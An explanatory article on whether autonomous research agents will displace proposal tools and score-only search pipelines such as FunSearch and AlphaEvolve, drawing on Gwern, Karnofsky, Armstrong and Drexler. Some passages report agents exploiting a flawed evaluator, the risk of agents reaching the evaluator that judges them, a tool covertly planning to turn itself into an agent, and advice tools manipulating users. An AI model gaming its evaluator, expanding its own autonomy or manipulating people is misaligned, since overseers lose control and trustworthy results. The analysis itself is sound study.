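# Commercial and scientific pressure toward autonomous discovery agents

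## Proposal tools, score-only pipelines and autonomous agents

AI systems for scientific discovery produce candidate answers to research questions, such as a hypothesis about a disease, the design of a new material or a faster algorithm. Most recent ones use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to write those candidates as text or code. Some systems only propose candidates, which people or a fixed scoring program then evaluate. Others also plan a line of research, run experiments and choose what to do next. Researchers and developers disagree about whether commercial and scientific pressure will lead autonomous systems to displace those that only propose, partly because the words "tool" and "agent" each cover several designs.

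### Four kinds of system

Nearly all of these designs have a generator and an evaluator. The generator, usually a language model, produces candidate solutions. The evaluator is the program, proof checker or experiment that tests a candidate and returns a score, which can be a number or a pass/fail verdict. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) uses the same two terms for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, and adds that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

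A proposal tool suggests hypotheses, designs or answers and leaves people to decide what to test or use. For example, a biologist might ask ChatGPT Deep Research to explain an odd measurement, then pick one of the explanations to test in the lab. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) calls such systems assistants and "fundamentally reactive", because they answer requests and pursue no research goal of their own. However, it also places assistants and agents on a continuum.

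A score-only pipeline is an automated loop in which the generator only submits candidates, a fixed evaluator scores them, and a preset search rule determines which earlier candidates the generator receives next.

An autonomous discovery agent plans a line of research, uses tools, runs experiments and chooses its next step with little human direction. Agentic search with a fixed evaluator is a mixed design between this and the score-only pipeline. An agent plans, runs trials and writes candidates in a closed workspace, while an evaluator it cannot change determines which candidates are accepted. The agent is usually a coding agent, a language model that reads files, writes and runs programs, and acts on the results over many steps.

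*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes describing autonomy with four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out physically, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Much of the work discussed here happens on computers, where execution is trivial, so asking who acts on the result is more useful there than asking who handles execution.

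| System | Who picks the question | Who picks the next trial | Who judges the result | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal tool | A person | A person, from the system's suggestions | A person, often by experiment | A person |
| Score-only pipeline | A person, who also supplies the evaluator | The search rule picks the starting material; the generator writes the candidate | The fixed evaluator | The search rule during the run, a person afterwards |
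| Agentic search with a fixed evaluator | A person, who also supplies the evaluator | The agent | The fixed evaluator | The agent during the run, a person afterwards |
| Autonomous discovery agent | A person sets a broad area; the agent picks questions within it | The agent | The agent at first, from its experiments; people usually have the last word | The agent |

The more common approach ranks systems on a single scale of autonomy, which fits some of these systems poorly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses six levels. A Level 1 system performs one bounded task, such as optimising a specified function, which fairly describes a score-only pipeline. A Level 3 system selects and executes experiments, analyses the results and updates a model within a predefined question. A score-only pipeline does most of that too, if running a program counts as an experiment.

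Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that generate and rank hypotheses, raises a similar difficulty. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lists it among autonomous research agents. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places both it and The AI Scientist, a system that automates the cycle from idea to finished paper, at a level where the AI executes and people verify. The two placements do not really conflict, because a system can do most of the work and still have no authority to certify it. Autonomous laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry out most of them, vary in the same way. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* mentions platforms that automate both selection and transport but depend on experts to identify the product.

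### The score-only loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced the loop in December 2023 under the name FunSearch. One of its test problems asks for the largest "cap set", a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero, counting modulo 3. The user writes an evaluator that returns the size of a proposed set if it is valid and nothing otherwise. The user can also supply a skeleton program, which here builds the set by repeatedly adding the permitted vector with the highest priority. Only the function that assigns priorities evolves, starting from a version that returns zero for every vector.

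From there the loop runs as follows.

1. The search rule picks one of several separate populations of programs, known as islands, and draws two programs from it, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
2. The system sorts the two by score, labels them as versions 0 and 1, and adds the empty header of a version 2. The language model writes the body.
3. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs (for cap sets, several dimensions) under limits on time and memory.
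4. The evaluator combines the scores across inputs, for example by averaging, and discards any program that overran its limits or gave invalid output.
5. The database stores what survives, together with its score, and the loop returns to the first step.

Periodically, the rule also clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a copy of a top program on a surviving island. This keeps some variety in the pool without letting hopeless populations use up the budget. The language model doesn't change during the run, so any improvement comes from the programs in its prompts and from the number of samples, which was on the order of a million for the published results.

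*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) keeps this loop and extends nearly every part of it. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language. The model receives a parent program to change and several others as inspiration, and returns edits to blocks that the user has marked. The prompt can also include equations, papers, earlier evaluation results, and instructions that a model wrote in a separate step. Evaluation can take hours on specialised chips, whereas FunSearch's evaluations had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. Candidates can go through increasingly difficult tests, which eliminate weak ones with little computation, and the evaluator can return several scores at once. Thousands of model samples are enough, whereas FunSearch used millions. The search rule combines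 islands with an approach inspired by MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate of each distinct type.

Neither system lets the model choose which past programs it receives. By the definitions above, AlphaEvolve is a score-only pipeline. Novikov and colleagues nonetheless call it a coding agent in their subtitle, and Laurynas Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced its general availability on Google Cloud as "a code optimization and discovery agent". Academic researchers have adopted the term too. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses "evolutionary coding agent" for any system with an executable evaluator, an archive of programs, one or more language models that write changes, and a procedure that selects what the models receive next.

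In the same study, Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four systems in this family and found that about 30% of the lines of code added during search were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. This is consistent with a generator that receives a few programs at a time and little of their history. They also point out that a score can rise because of a new algorithm, retuned constants in an old one, or overfitting to the evaluator, and that the score alone does not distinguish these.

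### Governing, proposing and judging

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, split the work of such a search into governing, proposing and judging. Governing means using the evidence so far to direct the rest of the search, by deciding which candidate to build on, which lessons to keep and when to change direction. Proposing means constructing the next candidate. Judging means determining whether a candidate is valid and how well it scores. In a score-only pipeline, the search rule governs, a single language model call proposes, and the evaluator judges.

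Designers can delegate any one of these to an agent and keep control of the others. *AgentGA* (2026) delegates only proposing. An evolutionary algorithm controls the overall search and selects which earlier work each new run inherits. A coding agent then works freely inside an isolated workspace, where it may study the inherited material, turn to it late or ignore it.

Giving an agent freedom in how it develops proposals already changes which problems a system can take on. Ai and colleagues applied their system, EvoTrias, to OR-Tools, an optimization library of about 680,000 lines of code. A single model call cannot propose a sensible change to the library because the code far exceeds what fits in a prompt. A coding agent can search the repository, trace how the relevant part works, choose which functions to edit, and fix its own errors before submitting a change.

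Current designers disagree about whether agents should do the governing. CORAL, another 2026 system, leaves it to the agents, which, according to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), can inspect all previous attempts and choose their own parents. Farahbakhsh and colleagues do the same in AgentDiscover. They argue that a designer who fixes a rule before the run is assuming they understand the problem better than the model will, and that under such a rule a stronger model improves only the candidates, not the search. Ai and colleagues leave governing to a program outside the agent. They argue that when an agent both writes candidates and records the lessons, nothing else checks those lessons, so the search narrows too early. In their own tests, letting the agent govern lowered scores and raised costs.

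The two groups agree that the agent should not be able to reach the evaluator that judges its work. AgentDiscover never places the evaluator in the agent's container; a server copies the submitted program and tests the copy elsewhere. EvoTrias forbids the agent to read the evaluator, isolates the evaluator where the benchmark permits, and blocks attempts to open its files. Sources disagree somewhat about how well other systems maintain this separation. *AgenticEvolve* describes CORAL's grader as hidden, while Ai and colleagues report that CORAL directs its agents to the evaluator's source code. Although AlphaEvolve gives models no role in governing, it lets a user assign part of the judging to a language model, which can grade qualities such as simplicity that are hard to write into a formula.

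### Fifteen circles in a square

Farahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate their system with the small geometry problem of placing 15 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. No circle may cross a side, so a radius cannot exceed the distance from the circle's centre to the nearest side. No two circles may overlap, so their radii cannot add up to more than the distance between their centres. An evaluator only has to check these conditions and add up the radii. A simple starting program lays out a four-by-four grid and leaves one place empty. If the square has sides of length 1, each circle has radius 1/8 and the score is 15/8, or 1.875.

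In a score-only pipeline, a person supplies the evaluator and the grid program and starts the loop. The search rule puts the grid program in a prompt. The model might return a version with staggered rows, which the evaluator rejects if two circles overlap, and then a version with circles of different sizes, which scores higher and goes into the database. The next prompt contains whatever the rule draws from the database. If the model's output suggests that large circles belong in the corners, the idea can be tested only by submitting a program that puts them there. Novikov and colleagues, who ran AlphaEvolve on this problem with 26 and 32 circles, often had it evolve search programs that spend a fixed time improving the best known arrangement. A single candidate can therefore do a great deal of searching, but the model still can't run its own tests before submitting it.

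An AgentDiscover run begins in a folder containing a task description and a summary of a database of past ideas, programs and scores. The agent first queries the database. In an actual circle-packing run, one query extracted the coordinates of every good arrangement from the stored code without opening a file. The agent then experiments, using tools from earlier sessions or writing new ones. For example, it might notice that once the centres are fixed, every condition on the radii is linear. It could then write a short program that finds the best radii for any set of centres by linear programming, a standard and fast method. With that program, it could try several hundred layouts in its own workspace and discard nearly all of them. After these experiments, the agent names the idea behind its best layout, predicts the score and submits.

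The server returns the official score and the number of submissions left. When progress stalls, or when continuing with a long history uses more resources than starting over, the agent records a lesson and stops. A new agent takes over with an empty context, the same database and all the tools written so far.

Both runs have the same question and official score, but in the second the agent decides which past attempts matter and how many private trials to make before a public one. An autonomous discovery agent would have even more freedom. Asked to study circle packing in general, it might judge the 15-circle case uninteresting, move to rectangles, write its own evaluator, and report a pattern nobody had asked about. No fixed score would cover such a report, so someone would have to judge whether the pattern was true and worth knowing.

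### Two meanings of "tool"

Proposal tools and score-only pipelines are both tools in the ordinary sense, since people set the goal and the system never revises it. A proposal tool stops after each suggestion until somebody acts on it, while a score-only pipeline keeps running. When candidate and evaluator are both programs, Farahbakhsh and colleagues note, the loop "needs no human intervention", so it can run through thousands of trials overnight. The complaint that people slow a system down therefore applies to proposal tools but not to score-only pipelines. Critics of score-only pipelines have to argue instead that a fixed search rule wastes what the model could contribute, or that too few scientific questions come with an evaluator.

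People do a good deal of work around the loop, however. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how researchers use AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered hidden constraints and flaws in the scoring only after seeing results. In the original AlphaEvolve work, the outside mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the mathematical problems that yielded new results and advised on how to pose them. Developers of automated systems often report hours of unattended running time, but that figure does not include this human work.

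## The argument that agents will displace tools

The best-known argument that agents will displace tools depends heavily on how much human work slows a discovery system. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, makes it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay with later additions. Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. In the essay, a "Tool AI" only computes answers, and people approve and carry out any action. An "Agent AI" acts on its own and learns from what happens. Gwern expects agents to displace tools because they are worth more commercially when nobody has to approve each step, and because they become more intelligent by choosing what to learn from.

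### The cost of waiting for a person

People who pay for AI usually want a result, and advice is only a means to it. Gwern's examples are a driver who simply wants to arrive, and an investor for whom excellent advice about a stock goes stale within microseconds. A system that acts on its own answers delivers the result directly. It also delivers it sooner, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, tells us how much sooner. If an improvement makes a share f of a process run s times faster, then

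speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here, 1 − f is the part of the process that the improvement does not affect. The speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of the whole process.

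How much removing human review speeds up research depends heavily on what else the cycle contains. Suppose a program computes a proposal in two minutes, and the proposal then waits eight hours for a person's review. The review takes up a fraction f = 480/482 of the cycle. Removing it makes the speedup of that step, s, infinite and leaves a two-minute cycle, which is 241 times faster. Doubling the program's speed instead would save one minute.

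Now suppose that analysis takes one day, a human decision two days and an experiment seven. Then f = 2/10, and removing the human decision cuts the cycle from ten days to eight, a 1.25-fold speedup. A robot that halved the experiment time would help more, cutting the cycle to six and a half days even with a person still making the decision.

How far an agent's speed can make up for worse judgement depends on the cycle. On these figures, if a failed trial wastes only time, an agent in the two-minute cycle can find as many good candidates per week as the person did even if its picks are good only 1/241 as often. In the laboratory cycle, its picks must be good at least 80% as often. Gwern likewise argues that once the rest of a process is fast, replacing the person can be worthwhile even if the AI is inferior in many other respects.

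Amdahl's law assumes that every step waits for the one before it. A reviewer who looks at fifty proposals in one eight-hour session delays each of them much less. The computing then takes 100 minutes and the review 480, a total of 11.6 minutes per proposal, so removing the review gives a speedup of about 5.8. Batching works only if the proposals don't depend on each other's results. In a search where each candidate builds on the last, work still has to stop for each review.

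The second part of the economic argument is that a person in the loop adds errors as well as delay. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing and the person picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made an error, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for this argument, however, because every game ends with an undisputed result. In much of science, the person who approves a step is also the one who would notice if the experiment were measuring the wrong thing.

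Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) similarly says that more agentic systems can be cheaper and more effective, and that the companies that build them may attract better scientists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for building non-agentic AI, but it also says that competition between laboratories and between countries is selecting for more autonomous systems.

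These arguments apply mainly to proposal tools. A score-only pipeline runs without an approval step that an agent could eliminate, so the economic pressure that favours agents over proposal tools also favours score-only pipelines over proposal tools.

The argument can still apply to score-only pipelines if we count the time spent on the whole project. Experts who use AlphaEvolve can spend months refining the goal. If they spend 90 days on that and the run takes two, a search that is twice as fast saves one day out of 92. An agent that could work out what to score would save far more, but it would have to write the evaluator, a job that even designers of agentic search don't currently give to agents.

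### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considers the second argument more important, and it would hold even if nobody were in a hurry. Some data are far more informative than others, and a system that can choose its data, its tests and how long to think about each problem will learn more from the same effort.

Choosing each measurement in light of earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find a material's melting point to within one degree, and knows it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A plan fixed in advance needs about 1,000 measurements, one for each degree. A chemist who looks at each result first can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on whether the sample melted, and keep halving the range. Ten measurements are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one. In general, the number of measurements needed for a precision of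 ε is proportional to 1/ε with the fixed plan and to log(1/ε) with the adaptive one. Gwern cites theoretical results of this form from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system selects the examples it will learn from.

The essay traces similar choices through every level of an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose which examples to show a network, and another program can choose the network's design. At the outermost level, a system can choose what to do in the world. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which brought it to a professional level. It then played against itself, reached positions that no human record contained, and became superhuman.

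Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give a newer version of the argument, predicting that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes them as saying that what AI can extract from human data is approaching a limit in mathematics, coding and science. If Silver and Sutton are right, a system that only recombines what people have written will eventually run out of new things to propose, and only trials can supply more.

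Real and simulated experiments support the general claim that adapting helps. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* reports simulations of two medical trials that could stop early. When the treatment worked, nine interim looks at the data reduced the expected number of patients by about 27% to 53%, compared with 12% to 27% for a single look. More looks also made the trials more likely to stop early with the wrong answer.

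*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published comparisons from materials science and chemistry laboratories where software picks each experiment. At the median, the reference method, usually random sampling, needed six times as many experiments as the software to reach the same result. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 100, and most comparisons were simulated using recorded results from finished experiments. The software's advantage tended to grow with the number of variables. It was largest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because the order of sampling matters less once a campaign has covered most of the possibilities. In one comparison, a program and 50 expert chemists tried to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program had passed them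 on average. The program found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

Adapting doesn't always bring gains of this size. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2024), in *On the power of adaption and randomization*, study how well an algorithm can reconstruct an unknown object from n measurements. They consider linear problems, in which both the measurements and the quantity of interest are linear functions of the object. If the set of possible objects is convex and symmetric about zero, and the algorithm makes no random choices, adapting reduces the worst-case error by at most a factor of two. Roughly, this is because the worst case includes an object for which every measurement returns zero. When every result is zero, an adaptive algorithm makes a sequence of measurements that could have been fixed in advance. Randomized algorithms can gain more by adapting.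 The limit doesn't apply to the melting-point problem, which isn't of this linear kind. So how much a system gains from choosing its own data depends on the structure of the problem, and can't be determined from Gwern's general argument.

The larger gap between this evidence and the conclusion about agents is that a preset rule made the choices in nearly every case. Halving a range is one such rule. The medical trials used stopping boundaries their designers had fixed in advance. The laboratories mostly used Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses a model of past results and its uncertainty to pick the next experiment. AlphaGo learned from a game whose fixed rules clearly determined the winner, so it did not choose its own goal.

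Many of Gwern's other examples have also become standard parts of systems that people still call tools. Attention, by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input, is part of the language models in both FunSearch and ChatGPT. A score-only pipeline adapts too, since its search rule uses the scores so far to pick the next starting material. The evidence therefore shows that adaptive systems often beat fixed plans, but not that an agent adapts better than a good search rule. Researchers have begun to test this by giving both the same score to optimize.

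### The superset argument

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act and simply answer the question, as a tool would, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. The agent's best strategy is therefore at least as valuable as the tool's, and it can be better where taking actions helps.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best strategy in each set. A laboratory gets whatever strategy its system has learned, which may be far from the best. Gwern recognises this and adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future to benefit from its exploration. The proof also assumes that V measures what people want.

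Learning when not to act and learning to use a wide choice of actions well are both harder than the proof makes them sound. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested agents that select training data for other AI models. With an open-ended prompt, they could run the whole process and raise scores, but they tended to settle into small changes to the current approach, even though nothing prevented them from trying very different strategies. The researchers then added guidance, which ranged from an optional list of strategies to a binding research protocol. A binding protocol can help a real agent that uses its options poorly, whereas the superset argument implies that it can never help, because it only removes options.

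Agents use up limited resources, both in training and during a search. Gwern grants that systems with more freedom are harder to build, can need much more computing to train, and sometimes need more data, but expects them to do better in the end. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, an agentic system called Meta-Harness reads a median of 82 files of past attempts in each iteration, and reading each file takes a call to the language model. A score-only pipeline could use those calls on new candidates. In a laboratory, an action can also use up a rare sample or a week on an instrument, and the agent can't get either back.

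*The right objective* is the condition that matters most for systems that work toward a score. If the score is flawed, a larger set of strategies contains more ways to exploit the flaw, and a better optimizer is more likely to find them. The highest attainable score still rises, but it measures the wrong quantity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested AgentDiscover on a signal-processing task. The system scored 0.93 with an evaluator from earlier work, which allowed cheating, and 0.79 after they corrected the evaluator. This was the largest drop among the five systems they compared, though AgentDiscover still came first with the corrected evaluator. Greater freedom can therefore give an agent an advantage while making the quality of the evaluator more important.

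### The Bitter Lesson and the search rule

The part of the second argument most relevant to score-only pipelines comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, saw the same sequence repeat across 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their knowledge of a problem into a system. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress then levelled off. Eventually a more general method that could use growing computing power overtook the system.

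The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton describes similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and says search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues base their case against preset search rules on this lesson. They find it ironic that systems meant to surpass human design give the language model, the one component that might do so, no influence over the search procedure. The model's training data covers the standard search methods, and as a coding agent it can implement them when they seem useful. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly describes hand-built search frameworks as external tutors that compensate for a model's limited ability to discover things by itself. If that description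 is right, these frameworks should matter less as models improve.

The best evidence against relying on a fixed search rule comes from *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026). It compares 30 rules with equal budgets on 12 combinations of language model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model samples. The baseline rule always modified the best program found so far. More elaborate rules added larger archives, occasional random choices, separate islands, or a tree search. No rule was reliably best across the 12 combinations. Variants of OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler alternatives, so the extra human design often did not improve results.

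However, Gupta and colleagues tried a remedy that a score-only pipeline can carry out without an agent. Because early scores in a run predicted final scores, they started several search rules at once, dropped those with weak early results, and gave the remaining budget to the others. This beat both picking one rule at random and running a fixed mixture. The study used fairly small models, with at most 120 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence on whether a much stronger model could direct the search better than this procedure does.

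Farahbakhsh and colleagues also cite Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem that no single search strategy is best on every problem. But an agent's habits amount to a search strategy too, so under the theorem it has no advantage unless it can recognise what sort of problem it has and change its approach to suit.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents carry out discovery as well as their transcripts suggest. Its agent designed algorithms in rounds of hypothesis, prediction, code, test and reconciliation, and every step appeared to matter. But when the researchers removed parts of the procedure, following a plan they had registered in advance, they found that it contributed little. They concluded that the agents had mostly been sampling what training had already put into the model. Supporters of the Bitter Lesson could reply that the scientific method was itself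 a human procedure imposed on the model, so Sutton would predict that it wouldn't help. That reading also fits the result, but it doesn't show that the agent was reasoning its way to discoveries.

It is also unclear which side of Sutton's history a score-only pipeline belongs on. The 1997 chess program won by running a human-designed search procedure on a very large scale. FunSearch also gets its results by using computing power to search, and its rule for choosing among islands contains no knowledge of cap sets. AgentDiscover has a database whose structure its designers chose, and a server that messages the agent after every submission to keep it on course. Both designs contain human decisions about how to search, but AgentDiscover contains fewer about which candidate to build on.

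Sutton fairly clearly favors agents, since the essay ends by wishing for "AI agents that can discover like we can". But Sutton also says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and that the gains from computing take slightly longer to arrive than a typical research project lasts. A company that wants a faster chip design this year can therefore accept the Bitter Lesson and still have good reason to use a hand-designed rule.

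### From tool to agent by degrees

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which is unusually capable, and the best plan will use them all as effectively as possible. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The plan might do this without saying so, either as a side effect or by leading people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it suggests, which would make it an agent in practice.

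Armstrong calls this a "somewhat weaker argument", and readers of the post disputed it. One replied that a tool instructed to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and then stop does not prevent the plan from being "make me an agent".

That answer applies to a system that people ask for plans. It hardly applies to a score-only pipeline, whose generator can only submit candidates for scoring. It applies more to a proposal tool in a laboratory. If a biologist asks the tool for the fastest way to find a treatment, it might well recommend that it order the experiments itself, and that advice might be sound.

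Another reader of Armstrong's post asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This version of the argument doesn't require the AI to have a clever plan. A laboratory might let its proposal tool look up papers, then run the analysis, then book instrument time, and then skip approval for cheap experiments. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions the related possibility that a system made entirely of specialized tools could acquire the properties of an agent even though none of its parts had them.

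Recent restatements put more weight on this kind of drift and the market pressure behind it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites Gwern, says that tools evolve toward agency because complex tasks require adapting plans under uncertainty and because constant human supervision is expensive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which supplements a 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI, adds that training AI to be more effective at hard problems tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not developers intended that. It also says that the leading companies are building agents deliberately, because users want them and investors are enthusiastic.

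Neither restatement is specifically about science, and the claim that complex tasks require autonomy is weakest where someone can write a good test of the answer. FunSearch solved the hard problem of finding a record-breaking cap set with a generator that planned no further than the next function. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that AI progress is likely to push toward systems that plan and act, because planning is useful for many tasks and may be difficult to keep out of sophisticated systems. But it allows for cases like FunSearch, noting that specialization is often advantageous and that a highly specialized system may have less need to plan.

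## The argument that tools can hold their place

Some authors argue that tools are safer than agents, others that tools are good enough to compete with agents, and others that tools could prevail if laws or buyers favoured them. Each claim needs separate evidence. A laboratory can accept that tools are safer and still buy an agent, so the safety claim does not answer Gwern's two points about the disadvantage of waiting for a person and the value of choosing what to learn from.

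### Computing an action without taking it

Gwern was answering a proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). The review explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator, did not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that worked on making superhuman AI safe. One objection was that the institute seemed to assume such an AI would be an agent.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share the same first step, which is to calculate from an existing data set which action would maximise some parameter. A tool then reports that action to the user, with its likely effects and other actions that score well, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can choose to build the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this.

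Suppose a chemistry laboratory is looking for a catalyst, and a tool and an agent use the same calculation to predict the next reaction's yield from past yields. The tool prints a ranking of 100 catalysts, while the agent sends the top one to a robot. The agent's prediction is no better than the tool's at this point. Its advantage comes from acting sooner and learning from the result.

That second advantage is a problem for Karnofsky, because in science the best answer often depends on data that nobody has yet. Karnofsky replied that a tool can treat D as fixed and, if more data would help, explain what to collect and why. A person then has to approve each experiment, which matters little when experiments are slow. Karnofsky also allowed that programmers could give a tool a few safe actions for gathering data, and could drop particular human reviews once those steps clearly worked as intended,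 though a tool with enough of these changes is hard to distinguish from an autonomous laboratory.

The separation is also easy to undo. Anyone with the catalyst tool can write a short program that runs the top-ranked reaction, adds the result to D and repeats the calculation. Karnofsky considered a version of this objection, that people would build agents to get ahead of rivals, and answered that the remedy was security measures to stop anyone launching unsafe agents. In that answer he didn't deny that a race would reward agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a post on an AI discussion forum, offers a different defence. It argues that people who could build a safe general AI could probably build an unsafe agent by the same methods, whether or not they had used tools as components, so the danger is no special reason to avoid tools.

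The agent that the short program creates is also limited. The catalyst loop still maximises yield, a target that a person chose, and it has no way to detect that yield was the wrong thing to measure. It is closer to a score-only pipeline than to an autonomous discovery agent. Automating the execution of plans removes the wait for a person but doesn't enable a system to choose good questions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that much software already acts without human approval. Stability control in cars and programs that place trades work this way because consulting a person would take too much time or effort, or would add too little. He also doubted that people could check a tool's reports. If a system proposed a DNA sequence whose protein would cure a cancer, he argued, no explanation would let a person confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. But researchers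 could make the protein and test it without following the reasoning. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger where the test is slow or dangerous, or where experts disagree about what it measures.

By 2016, Karnofsky was less confident in the tool approach. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. One attraction of tools had been that people could see how they reached their answers, but modern methods made this very hard. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

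### Research as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most direct argument that tools can compete. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, starts by observing that people value AI for the tasks it performs, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Drexler calls these services. Developing a new service is also a set of tasks, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, testing it and monitoring it in use. If AI can automate these too, a growing collection of services could eventually do everything expected of a general-purpose agent, including speeding up AI research. No single system would need goals of its own, and an agent that rewrote itself would add risk but nothing that buyers need.

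Drexler works through the example of engineering design. One component discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the conversation into a technical specification. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A shared library stores the results for reuse. This core closely resembles the loop that FunSearch ran four years later.

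A model with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task. This is one reply to the objection that a single language model now does many of the jobs Drexler expected specialised systems to do. Drexler's example is translation, where knowing a lot of chemistry improves the translation of a chemistry paper, but the job still ends when the paper is translated. FunSearch likewise used a general language model for a narrow task.

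Drexler answers the argument about human delay by distinguishing participation, guidance and monitoring. People participate in a research loop when it has to wait for them. They guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, and they monitor it by watching for problems that call for intervention. Only participation slows the loop down, so a person who writes an evaluator on Monday and reads the results on Tuesday can guide thousands of trials without delaying any of them. Drexler makes this argument about basic research on AI methods, though, and expects applications that directly affect people to need much more human involvement.

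Drexler concedes that competition will push people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions are less urgent, have higher stakes and often lack clear criteria. For these decisions, a system that could make an excellent choice could just as well suggest several excellent options. In research, software would choose which of a thousand simulations to run next, while people would choose which disease to study. That choice may commit a laboratory for years, so a week of human thought adds almost nothing to the total time.

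Drexler applies the same reasoning to cancer research, which critics had used as an example of a goal too broad to give an AI safely. He points out that this research consists of very different activities, such as developing techniques, modelling biological systems, allocating money and treating patients. Separate AI systems could help with each. Laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of much of this work, so a product that left people out would not meet buyers' needs.

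A proposal tool could still do harm by manipulating the people who use it. To prevent this, Drexler proposes optimising advice for the result it would have if the client accepted it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and the client would accept it half the time, plan B is worth 8 and the client would accept it nine times in ten, and a rejected plan is worth nothing. A tool that maximises the overall result would recommend B, with an expected value of 7.2 against 5, but it could do better by exaggerating the merits of A until the client agreed. A tool that maximises the result given acceptance would recommend A, and exaggerating would not improve its score. But Drexler warns that developers who compete for users may sell whichever tool gives the most appealing advice. Market pressure can therefore favour bad tools over good ones, as well as agents over tools.

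Drexler's case is weak as an argument for tools mainly because the services he describes include agents. He expects AI developers to supply stable agents for bounded tasks, and a coding agent that spends two days improving one program would qualify. Drexler argues against a single agent with open-ended goals, and that argument is no reason to think that a score-only pipeline will outperform agentic search.

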